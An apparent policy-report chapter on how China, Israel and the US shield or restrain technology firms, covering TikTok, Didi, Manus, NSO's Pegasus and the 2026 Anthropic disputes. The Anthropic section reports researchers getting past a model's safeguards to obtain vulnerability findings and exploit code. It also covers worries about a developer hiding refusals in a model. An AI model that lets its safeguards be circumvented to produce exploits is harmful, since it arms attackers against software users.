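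A subsidy alone does not show that the Chinese government is shielding a company from foreign pressure. ITIF (2025) cites a count by the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, in which more than 99% of 5,260 listed Chinese firms received subsidies in 2022, worth a total of €35.3 billion. A useful study therefore has to compare the subsidies given to companies under sanctions with those given to similar companies that were not.

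*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) is the most careful attempt to measure whether subsidies rose for Chinese companies under US sanctions. It covers manufacturing and information technology companies traded in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2015 to 2022, and matches each company on the US Entity List with one not on the list that had similar productivity, ownership and past subsidies. The matching matters because companies with larger subsidies were more likely to be put on the list. Subsidies to the sanctioned companies rose by about 23% relative to their matches, but only in the first year. When the sample was split, the rise was statistically significant only for companies whose suppliers could expect Washington to refuse a licence.

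The average subsidy in the Kiel count is about €6.7 million, so a 23% rise would add roughly €1.5 million, a small sum for a company that has lost its chip supplier.

In *Sanction Busting or Industry Boosting*, a set of slides from Harvard, Li finds more generous help, about $14.4 million in extra subsidies for each listed company in the three years after it was sanctioned. Li also compared government contracts for 270 sanctioned companies and 4,655 of their competitors. Both groups won about 14 more contracts each within two years, which suggests that Beijing was building up an industry Washington had attacked rather than protecting particular firms.

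A third study, *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, reports that listing raised companies' research spending relative to their size by 16.6% the following year, partly through subsidies. Hayakawa and Yang doubt that kind of result because in their data the companies' total assets shrank while research spending stayed about the same, which raises the ratio without an increase in spending.

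The Chinese government responded similarly to tariffs. Bernard, Li and Zu (2025) found in *How China Responded to the Trade War* that listed firms more exposed to American tariffs got higher subsidies, and that the money went mainly to politically connected firms rather than the most productive ones.

The evidence for a modest increase in support is thin. Two of the studies are preliminary papers and one is a slide deck. Huawei, the best-known target of the sanctions, has no listed shares, so it is missing from every result based on listed companies, including those in the best study.

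Researchers also disagree about how much the companies suffered. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that listing cut revenue by 58% and employment by 33%, though on average it did not put companies out of business. Song and Xiao (2025), in *More Sanctions, More Development*, report that most listed enterprises were largely unaffected. The first study includes private companies, which may get less state help. Each conclusion is also unsurprising given its source, since the first team works for MITRE, a contractor to the US government, and the second published in a Chinese foreign-policy journal. Whatever the size of the losses, state money did not restore Huawei's access to the best chips.

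### TikTok and the recommendation algorithm

In the dispute over TikTok, China controlled technology that the Americans needed. In August 2020 Trump ordered the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business, arguing that Beijing could use the app to collect Americans' data. On 28 August, while bidders including Microsoft and Oracle were in talks, China's commerce and science ministries revised their catalogue of controlled technologies for the first time since 2008. They added several items, including the technology that makes TikTok successful, which uses data analysis to recommend content to individual users.

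The catalogue lists "prohibited" technologies, which companies may not export, and "restricted" ones, such as the recommendation technology, which they may export only with the government's permission. To export a restricted technology, a company must apply for and receive a letter of intent before holding substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer, then apply for an export licence after signing a contract. Two days after the revision, ByteDance said it would comply strictly.

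American courts blocked Trump's attempts to ban TikTok, and President Biden withdrew the underlying orders in 2021. Congress then passed a law, which Biden signed in April 2024, giving ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell the app. After that, app stores and hosting companies that carried TikTok would face fines of up to $5,000 per user. The law also ruled out continued cooperation between TikTok and ByteDance on the algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline.

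Trump, back in office, declined to enforce the law and repeatedly postponed the deadline. A deal was nearly ready in April 2025 when he announced his worldwide tariffs. According to press reports, ByteDance then told the White House that Beijing would not approve a sale until the two countries had discussed trade. Trump had suggested a few days earlier that he might cut tariffs on China in return for approval. The two governments agreed on a framework in September, and the deal closed on 22 January 2026.

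Under the deal, a new joint venture runs TikTok's data protection, content moderation and algorithm in the United States. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, each own 15%. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the 20% at which American law would treat the venture as Chinese-controlled. Most of the rest belongs to other investors, several of whom already held shares in ByteDance. The venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American users' data, which Oracle stores. ByteDance keeps TikTok's American advertising and online shopping businesses.

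ByteDance did much better than Congress intended when it passed the 2024 law. It remains the largest shareholder in the venture, still owns the algorithm and runs the parts of the business that earn the money. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, questioned whether the licence was compatible with the law's ban on cooperation. China's export control helped ByteDance, but so did the American courts in 2020 and a president who wanted to keep the app and chose not to enforce the law.

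### A licence can protect a company and bind it

The export control helped ByteDance by making it harder for the US government to force a sale of TikTok. A buyer that paid for TikTok without the algorithm would have got a famous name and a large audience, but might soon have lost the audience. To get the algorithm, the US government had to negotiate with the Chinese government, which could ask for things that ByteDance had no power to demand, such as lower tariffs. ByteDance could also truthfully tell the Americans that the decision was not its own.

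ByteDance could not decide on its own whether to sell TikTok. If a buyer had offered a good price for the whole business in April 2025, ByteDance's shareholders, about 60% of them international investors by the company's account, might well have preferred the money to the risk of a ban that would leave them with nothing. Beijing could still have refused the export licence to keep the technology and avoid appearing to give in, and the shareholders would have borne the loss if a ban had followed.

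This did not happen because the interests of the company and the government overlapped enough. But the state can use the same licence to block a sale that everyone at the company wants.

### Ant and Alibaba

Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, runs Alipay, one of China's two main payment apps. It planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise about $34 billion, more than any company ever had. On 24 October Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, said in a speech in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

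Ma's speech probably explains the timing, and The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping personally decided to stop the share sale. But the regulators also had a serious reason to intervene. Ant arranged consumer and small-business loans worth about 2.1 trillion yuan but kept only around 2% of them on its own books, while banks and investors held the rest. Ant therefore collected fees on the loans but lost very little if borrowers did not repay. Draft rules published on the day of the summons would have made online lenders fund at least 30% of any loan made jointly with a bank. Ant would have needed far more capital, and the price investors were about to pay for its shares did not reflect this.

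Alibaba's turn came the next spring. On 10 April 2021 the market regulator fined it 18.2 billion yuan, then about $2.8 billion, for making merchants choose between its platforms and those of its rivals. A shop that also sold through a competitor such as JD.com could lose its place in Alibaba's promotions and search results. The regulator set the fine at 4% of Alibaba's sales in China in 2019:

456 billion × 4% ≈ 18.2 billion yuan.

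Relative to sales, Alibaba's fine was many times larger than any European fine under the Digital Markets Act. Alibaba accepted the penalty "with sincerity", thanked the regulator for its oversight and did not appeal. In October the regulator fined Meituan, a food-delivery company, 3.4 billion yuan for the same practice.

Officials described the crackdown as a campaign against the "disorderly expansion of capital". It reflected ordinary regulatory concerns about lending, monopoly and personal data, which American and European authorities share. The government also wanted private companies and their founders to recognise its authority over them. It took a 1% stake and a board seat in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary that April, while defending the parent company abroad. These motives are hard to separate, partly because the Chinese government makes its decisions in secret, but foreign pressure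 does not seem to have been a motive in the cases of Ant and Alibaba.

The campaign cost Chinese technology companies hundreds of billions of dollars in market value, and the government softened its tone as the economy slowed. In July 2023 it closed the Ant case with a fine of about 7.1 billion yuan. In February 2025 Xi invited leading entrepreneurs to a meeting in Beijing, with Huawei's Ren Zhengfei in the front row and Jack Ma among the guests.

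### Didi and American disclosure rules

Foreign demands mattered for Didi, which handled most of China's ride-hailing trips. It raised $4.4 billion by listing in New York on 30 June 2021. On 2 July the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, opened a security review and stopped Didi from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app. The regulator had reportedly suggested beforehand that Didi delay the listing and check its data security, but had not formally forbidden the listing.

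Companies listed in America must give information to investors and regulators, and Congress had just increased the demands on Chinese ones. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Trump signed in December 2020, requires the Securities and Exchange Commission to ban trading in a company's shares if American inspectors cannot examine its auditor's work for three years in a row (Congress later cut this to two). It also requires such companies to name any Communist Party officials on their boards. But Chinese law forbids companies from giving documents about their securities business to foreign regulators without permission. A Chinese company listed in New York could not obey both governments unless they reached an agreement.

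Audit papers are mostly about money, but they can include contracts, customer records and samples of transactions. Didi also held detailed maps and knew where hundreds of millions of people travelled. In 2015 its researchers worked with the state news agency on an article that used ride data to compare how late staff at different ministries worked. A foreign intelligence service with the same data could do this kind of analysis for its own purposes.

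There is no public evidence that American regulators asked for trip data or received any. Didi said in July 2021 that it stored its Chinese users' data in China and could not possibly pass it to the United States. The disclosure rules therefore explain Beijing's worry about a New York listing better than they explain the severity of the punishment. Didi had also gone ahead with the listing despite a warning, only months after Beijing halted Ant's share sale, and leaving that unpunished would have weakened the regulator.

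On 3 December 2021, a day after the American regulator completed its rules for the new law, Didi announced it would delist its shares from New York. It delisted the following June, by which time its shares had fallen by more than 80%. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined Didi 8.0 billion yuan, more than 4% of its yearly revenue, for illegally collecting data, including 107 million facial-recognition records of passengers. The agency also said Didi had seriously endangered national security, but gave no details. By then, new rules required any platform with data on more than a million users to pass a security review before listing abroad.

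Beijing could have negotiated over the American law on Didi's behalf before acting against the company. In August 2022 the two countries did agree to let American inspectors examine Chinese companies' audits in Hong Kong, which saved Alibaba and many others from a forced delisting, but Didi had delisted from New York two months earlier. Beijing resisted when Washington tried to take TikTok from its Chinese owner, but it acted against Didi because Didi was willing to accept American rules that might have exposed Chinese data.

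### Manus and the controls on AI

China's treatment of its AI companies in 2026 looks more like the Didi case than the Huawei one. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports on its own. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when the product came out in March 2025. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that the company laid off staff in China that summer and became a Singapore company. The move followed a $75 million investment led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark and let the company get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

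Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion at the end of December 2025. Chinese authorities opened an investigation almost immediately, and in the spring the country's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the companies to undo the deal on national security grounds. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law".

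An acquisition is awkward to reverse once the two companies have joined their systems. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data and told employees to stop using Manus's tools, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told some customers to save their work before it deleted everything they had created since the sale. It blamed "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" without naming China. The founders were running the company again by September, and the Chinese technology group Tencent was under discussion as its largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

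Manus had its headquarters in Singapore, but Beijing treated it as a Chinese company because Chinese engineers had built its technology in China. *Engineering Competition*, published by Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, describes China's National Security Law of 2015 as an overarching justification for any market intervention the state considers necessary. American pressure had helped push Manus out of China, and Beijing then prevented an American company from benefiting. Neither Singapore nor China protected the founders, who had wanted to sell.

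In October 2026 Beijing proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the export-control catalogue it had used for TikTok. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26. The prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

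AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that under the draft, installing a model that contains restricted technology on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it over the internet would not. For example, a bank in Jakarta that wanted a Chinese model to read loan applications could send them to the developer's computers in China and get the answers back without a licence. If the bank wanted to run the model on its own machines to keep customers' data in Indonesia, the developer might have to apply for one. The draft would exempt technology that a company has already released openly, which matters because many of the best Chinese models are free to download.

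China's proposed controls on AI exports could let developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad under closer supervision, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026). The companies already need the state's approval to offer a model to the public at home, and must meet its content and security standards to get it. Lawfare describes this system as filtering firms for compliance. Washington also restricted one of its own AI developers, Anthropic, in 2026.

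The catalogue was still a proposal in late October, but a separate rule requiring companies to register in advance took effect the day Beijing published the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026). Because the draft covers agents as well as models, the next Chinese founders who want to sell to a company like Meta may need a letter of intent from the government before negotiating and an export licence after signing.

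## Israel and the spyware maker NSO Group

Israel also uses export licences to control what a leading technology company may sell abroad, but unlike China it depends on the United States for weapons and diplomatic support. NSO Group, based near Tel Aviv, makes Pegasus, a program that governments use to spy on mobile phones. When NSO came under American pressure, Israel both shielded and restrained the company. In July 2020 it secretly seized NSO's files to keep them out of an American court. In November 2021, the month the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible for its cyber exports from 102 to 37.

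### What NSO sells

Pegasus can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything. It then copies messages, calls and locations, and can switch on the microphone and camera. End-to-end encryption offers little protection, because the spyware reads messages on the phone, where they are decrypted. A police force that cannot make Apple unlock a backup can get much the same material with Pegasus.

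NSO has licensed Pegasus to foreign police and intelligence agencies since 2011. Robinson writes in *How Israel's Pegasus Spyware Stoked the Surveillance Debate* that Mexico reportedly used it to help capture the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. Other customers spied on journalists, activists and political opponents. NSO maintains that it cannot monitor how customers use Pegasus, though it has ended several contracts over reported abuses.

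The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2025) describes how NSO got into phones through WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. NSO reverse-engineered WhatsApp's code and built a modified version of the app, which it used to install Pegasus on phones through WhatsApp's servers. When WhatsApp fixed one weakness, NSO redesigned its software to get around the fix. About 1,400 people's phones were targeted.

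### A licence for every sale

The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007* (2007) normally requires two licences, much as China's rules for restricted technologies do. A company needs a marketing licence before it negotiates with a foreign customer and an export licence before it delivers. The ministry can add conditions to a licence at any time or revoke it. The company may contest a decision, but not on grounds of state security or foreign relations.

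Foreign relations are among the law's stated aims, so the ministry may lawfully approve or refuse a sale for diplomatic reasons, and it seems to have done both. All Israel News quotes a January 2022 New York Times investigation, which found that Mexico and Panama shifted their positions in key United Nations votes after getting access to Pegasus. Nearly every country that signed the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements to normalise relations with Israel, also received Pegasus. Israeli officials deny trading Pegasus for diplomatic support, and Robinson points out that other factors could have influenced the votes.

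Israeli defence officials stopped Ukraine from buying Pegasus because they feared upsetting Russia, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in PBS's *The Pegasus Project Live Blog*. NSO lost the sale because of Israeli foreign policy rather than anything the company had done.

### WhatsApp sues and Israel takes the files

WhatsApp sued NSO in California on 29 October 2019. Although the plaintiff was a company and not a government, an American judge could order NSO to hand over documents, pay damages and change its business. NSO claimed immunity because it had worked for foreign governments. UC Davis School of Law's *NSO Group Loses Immunity Claim at the Ninth Circuit* explains that an appeals court rejected this claim in 2021 because the American statute on foreign state immunity rules out immunity for a private company of this kind. The Biden administration later advised the Supreme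 Court not to hear the case, noting that no foreign state had supported NSO's claim.

Israel secretly helped NSO when WhatsApp sought the company's internal documents in June and July 2020. Senior Israeli officials met NSO's representatives a day after the requests arrived, according to a Guardian report quoted by Lawfare. Days later, at the government's request, a Tel Aviv judge ordered the seizure of files from NSO's offices. The government had told the judge that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security and foreign relations. Another order barred the Israeli press from reporting the seizure. *Israel Maneuvered to Prevent Disclosure of State Secrets amid WhatsApp vs NSO* (Rueckert and Pfenniger, 2024) revealed it four years later.

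They also found signs that Israel's justice ministry had removed references to Israel's use of NSO's technology from the company's request to dismiss the case. The ministry paid an American law firm more than $88,000 for work in February 2020 alone.

Much of this evidence comes from stolen emails and files. Amnesty International's technical staff found indications that the hackers were in Iran's time zone. They could not verify the emails but saw no obvious tampering in other files. Rueckert and Pfenniger confirmed their main findings with separate sources and another official document. The ministry denies that it obstructed the case. A government may have legitimate reasons to protect secrets held by a defence contractor, and the American court did not require NSO to name its customers.

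Israel kept many of its secrets, but the secrecy was less useful to NSO. The company offered its source code on the condition that only Israeli citizens in Israel could view it, which closely matches Israel's export law. That law requires a licence to give defence know-how to anyone abroad or to a foreigner inside Israel. Judge Phyllis Hamilton treated this condition as a major reason to impose sanctions on NSO, according to The Record's *Judge rules NSO Group liable for hack of 1400 WhatsApp users*, and in December 2024 she ruled that the company had broken American law.

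NSO did better against Apple, which sued it in November 2021. Apple dropped the case in September 2024, two months after the seizure became public, because it feared exposing its security methods.

### The revelations and the American blacklist

In July 2021 a group of news organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation based on a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers. OCCRP's *Israeli-Made Spyware Used to Monitor Journalists and Activists Worldwide* (2021) named reporters in Hungary, India and Azerbaijan among the victims. NSO denied that the numbers belonged to Pegasus targets. Amnesty examined about seventy of the phones and found that more than half had been hacked with Pegasus. The list also included a number used by the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

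On 3 November the US Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware company, on the Entity List, the blacklist it had used to restrict American supplies to Huawei. The department said that foreign governments had used the companies' products against officials, journalists and others. The FBI had itself bought Pegasus, but said it had done so only to study it.

The listing made lenders and buyers wary. NSO had been discussing a sale to French investors, but it soon lost its new chief executive and faced possible bankruptcy, according to The Record's *Israel restricts cyberweapons export list by two-thirds, from 102 to 37 countries*.

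Foreign Minister Yair Lapid publicly said that NSO was a private company and that its US blacklisting had nothing to do with Israeli government policy. Two days later, The New York Times quoted senior Israeli officials who said the government would lobby Washington to reverse the decision because it considered the spyware important to its foreign policy. In June 2022, Axios reported another Israeli request to remove NSO from the blacklist. The Biden administration left the company on it.

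### From 102 countries to 37

The same government was tightening its own export controls. *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE* (Orbach, 2021) reported on 25 November that the defence ministry had issued a new cyber export list early that month. The 37 remaining countries were mostly Western democracies, including all 27 EU members except Hungary and Poland. Of the ten countries where the leaked phone numbers were concentrated, only India was on the new list.

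In early December, Israel also published a stricter declaration that governments must sign before buying a cyber system. Israel warned that it could shut down systems used for anything but fighting terrorism and serious crime, according to DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* (2021). Israel Defense's *Israel tightens cyber export supervision, ahead of US Summit for Democracy* pointed out that the declaration appeared just before President Biden's summit, which was to discuss surveillance technology.

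It is hard to say how much of this Washington caused. The ministry gave no reason for cutting the list, and Orbach thought it unclear whether officials had known that the American blacklisting was coming. Israel had begun reviewing its exports after the July revelations, and its officials had recently met secretly with the French about Macron's phone. Foreign pressure is nonetheless the best explanation. Around 2018 Israel had made spyware sales easier despite criticism from human rights groups, according to *Israel Eases Rules on Cyber Weapons Exports Despite Criticism*, a Reuters report in The Algemeiner. The main domestic scandal, over claims that Israeli police had used Pegasus on citizens, broke only in January 2022. American pressure probably mattered most, because France had no comparable leverage over Israel or NSO, but the evidence does not separate the effects of American and French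 pressure.

The cut was also smaller than it sounded. Reuters' *Israel slashes list of countries that can buy cyber tech* (2021) relayed Calcalist's report that countries off the list would be barred from buying, but The Record corrected its article to say that companies could still sell to them with a special permit. Herzog, an Israeli law firm, says the ministry's list of "permitted countries" exempts sellers from needing a marketing licence. If the 2021 list worked the same way, a company that wanted to sell to Saudi Arabia needed permission before approaching the customer and again before delivering. This would have made sales slower and riskier for the company, but still possible.

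The industry still considered the export limits a "major blow", according to Israel Hayom's *Israel to limit sale of cyber technology to dozens of countries* (2021). Orbach put the revenue of Israel's whole cybersecurity sector at $10 billion a year, with about a tenth from offensive tools, so at most about $1 billion a year was at stake.

Existing customers seem to have been less affected. Mexico was not on the list but continued to use Pegasus against human rights activists, and Israel did nothing to stop it, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Times of Israel's *Mexico continues to target activists with Israeli-made Pegasus spyware*. Serbia was not on the list either, but *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, concludes with high confidence that someone used Pegasus in 2026 to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, a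 prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. The attacker may have been working under an old contract, a special permit or another country's licence.

Israel has since started to relax its export rules. In November 2025 the defence ministry's director general approved a much longer list of countries where companies can market unclassified products without a licence, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports* (2025). Draft regulations of July 2026 would extend the exemption to some classified products, according to Herzog's *Client Update* (2026). Neither account mentions spyware, so the change may not help NSO.

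### A smaller penalty and American owners

In May 2025 a California jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, 376 times as much. On 17 October Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the compensation, for a total of $4,447,190.

She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users, which may cost the company far more. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", and she had no doubt that WhatsApp was an important target or that NSO would target it again. In December she refused to suspend the order while NSO appealed. The order binds the company but not its government customers, as NSO stressed in a statement quoted by Calcalist.

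Enforcing the order has been difficult. In June 2026 Meta asked the court to hold NSO in contempt over new phishing attempts, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). Its investigator had found 23 WhatsApp accounts with technical traces that the company associated with NSO. Smalley's *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026) reports that Hamilton refused in October because WhatsApp had not provided enough evidence. WhatsApp had held back details that could teach spyware makers how to avoid detection. Whenever it suspects a breach, it may again have to choose between revealing such details and risking another refusal.

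Meanwhile, NSO looked for help in the United States. In October 2025 it confirmed that American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds had acquired it. David Friedman, Trump's first-term ambassador to Israel, became chairman. Executives hoped the sale would help remove the company from the blacklist, Kabri reported in *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group*. The listing applies only to foreign companies, so an American corporate structure might make it redundant, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump*.

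In June 2026 NSO was still on the blacklist. It was also still based in Israel and regulated there, so its new owners still need the defence ministry's permission to export. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, reports that Polish prosecutors had charged nine people in December over the previous government's use of Pegasus, and that Prime Minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO had been able to access the data collected. The company has said for years that it cannot see what its customers collect.

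### Why Israel did both

Washington threatens trade retaliation when Europe fines American technology firms, but Israel could not respond to the US blacklisting of NSO in the same way. Israel receives $3.8 billion a year in American military aid, about sixteen times NSO's 2020 revenue, and relies on American vetoes at the UN Security Council. A trade threat would have put that support at risk for a company worth much less.

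Israel's export law reflects this dependence. In 2000 the United States made Israel cancel the sale of a radar aircraft to China, and in 2005 the two countries argued over Israeli drones that China had bought. Israel then strengthened its export controls. Port2Port's *Israel Passes New Export Control Law* (2007) describes more than two years of preparation in coordination with the United States and other allies. When the United States objected to spyware sales in 2021, Israel already had export controls it could use to make a concession.

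Shortening the list of countries could also offer the Biden administration a step towards its goal of fewer abuses, without requiring Israel to disclose the documents WhatsApp sought in the California court. Those documents might reveal Israel's customers and its own use of Pegasus.

A change of government does not seem to explain the combination. Benjamin Netanyahu was prime minister when Israel seized the files and Naftali Bennett was when it cut the list, but Benny Gantz was defence minister both times. Bennett's government was also preparing to lobby for NSO in the same month that it tightened the rules.

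Both policies protected Israel's interests more reliably than NSO's. The seizure protected state secrets, while the company faced sanctions for withholding evidence. The shorter list helped placate an ally at the expense of Israeli exporters. Israel kept special permits, so it could still approve a sale to a country such as Saudi Arabia when it thought the diplomatic benefit justified another dispute with the United States.

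## Washington's own restrictions on Anthropic in 2026

The US government restricted Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude AI models, with no sign that any foreign government had asked it to. Israel, by contrast, tightened its spyware rules largely because the US government was angry. In March 2026 the Pentagon barred Claude from its systems because Anthropic insisted on two limits on military use. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, and allied governments lobbied to regain access.

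### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute.

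Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law predates what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would hold a veto over the military. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) makes the Pentagon's case that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the armed forces unsure what they can rely on.

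On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable.

Amodei refused. On the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. No American company had received one before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

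As with the tariffs over digital taxes, the posts went well beyond what the law allowed. The law Hegseth cited lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems, but it does not let him forbid contractors to deal with that supplier elsewhere. Government lawyers later accepted in court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

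The restrictions were unusual because the government was punishing Anthropic for being too cautious. They took away customers but did not stop the company from building or releasing anything. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. On 5 June, a national security directive extended the Pentagon's position to the whole industry by requiring agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

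### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation and the wider boycott in March, and on 27 August she ruled them unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

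Lin thought the evidence of danger was thin. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum in which an official warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But the company cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The same official emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that "we are very close here" on a contract.

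On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The government had already told that court that Lin's ruling concerned a different decision under a different statute (MLex, 2026, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*).

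The two courts may have had different kinds of sabotage in mind. Lin's strongest finding concerns a model that the military has already installed. A developer could still train a refusal into the next version before handing it over, which seems closer to what worried Katsas. Lin considered this and pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Neither court was well placed to answer the technical question of whether testing would catch a well-hidden refusal.

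For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, while Lin's order protects Anthropic's other business. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

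### Eighteen days of export controls

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were asking for more of it. In April Anthropic had introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and offered it to a small group of organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing so they could repair their own systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) was among the users.

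On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, which was built on the same underlying system but had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

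On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The rule applied both inside and outside the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

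Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The shutdown affected even the NSA, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | The public, worldwide | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Letter requiring a licence | Nobody | Nobody |
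| 26 June | Second letter, with exemptions | Nobody | About 100 American companies and agencies |
| 1 July | Access returns, a day after the controls end | The public, worldwide | A set of American organisations, with talks on adding others |

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

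Lutnick's letter caused so much disruption in large part because, unlike the Chinese and Israeli licensing rules, it took effect three days after the product had gone on sale worldwide.

### The "is-informed" letter

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for exports the published rules would otherwise allow. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was new in that it covered every foreigner in the world.

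An is-informed letter is also very quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such a letter does not need approval from the other departments that review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The government could therefore restrict Anthropic in an afternoon, while a Section 301 tariff on the company's behalf would take months.

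Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, raises several doubts about whether the letter was lawful. Export law covers "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The department had never treated a model itself as technology, although a Biden-era rule covered model weights, the numbers that training produces. The letter did not identify the item that Fable or Mythos would help make or use.

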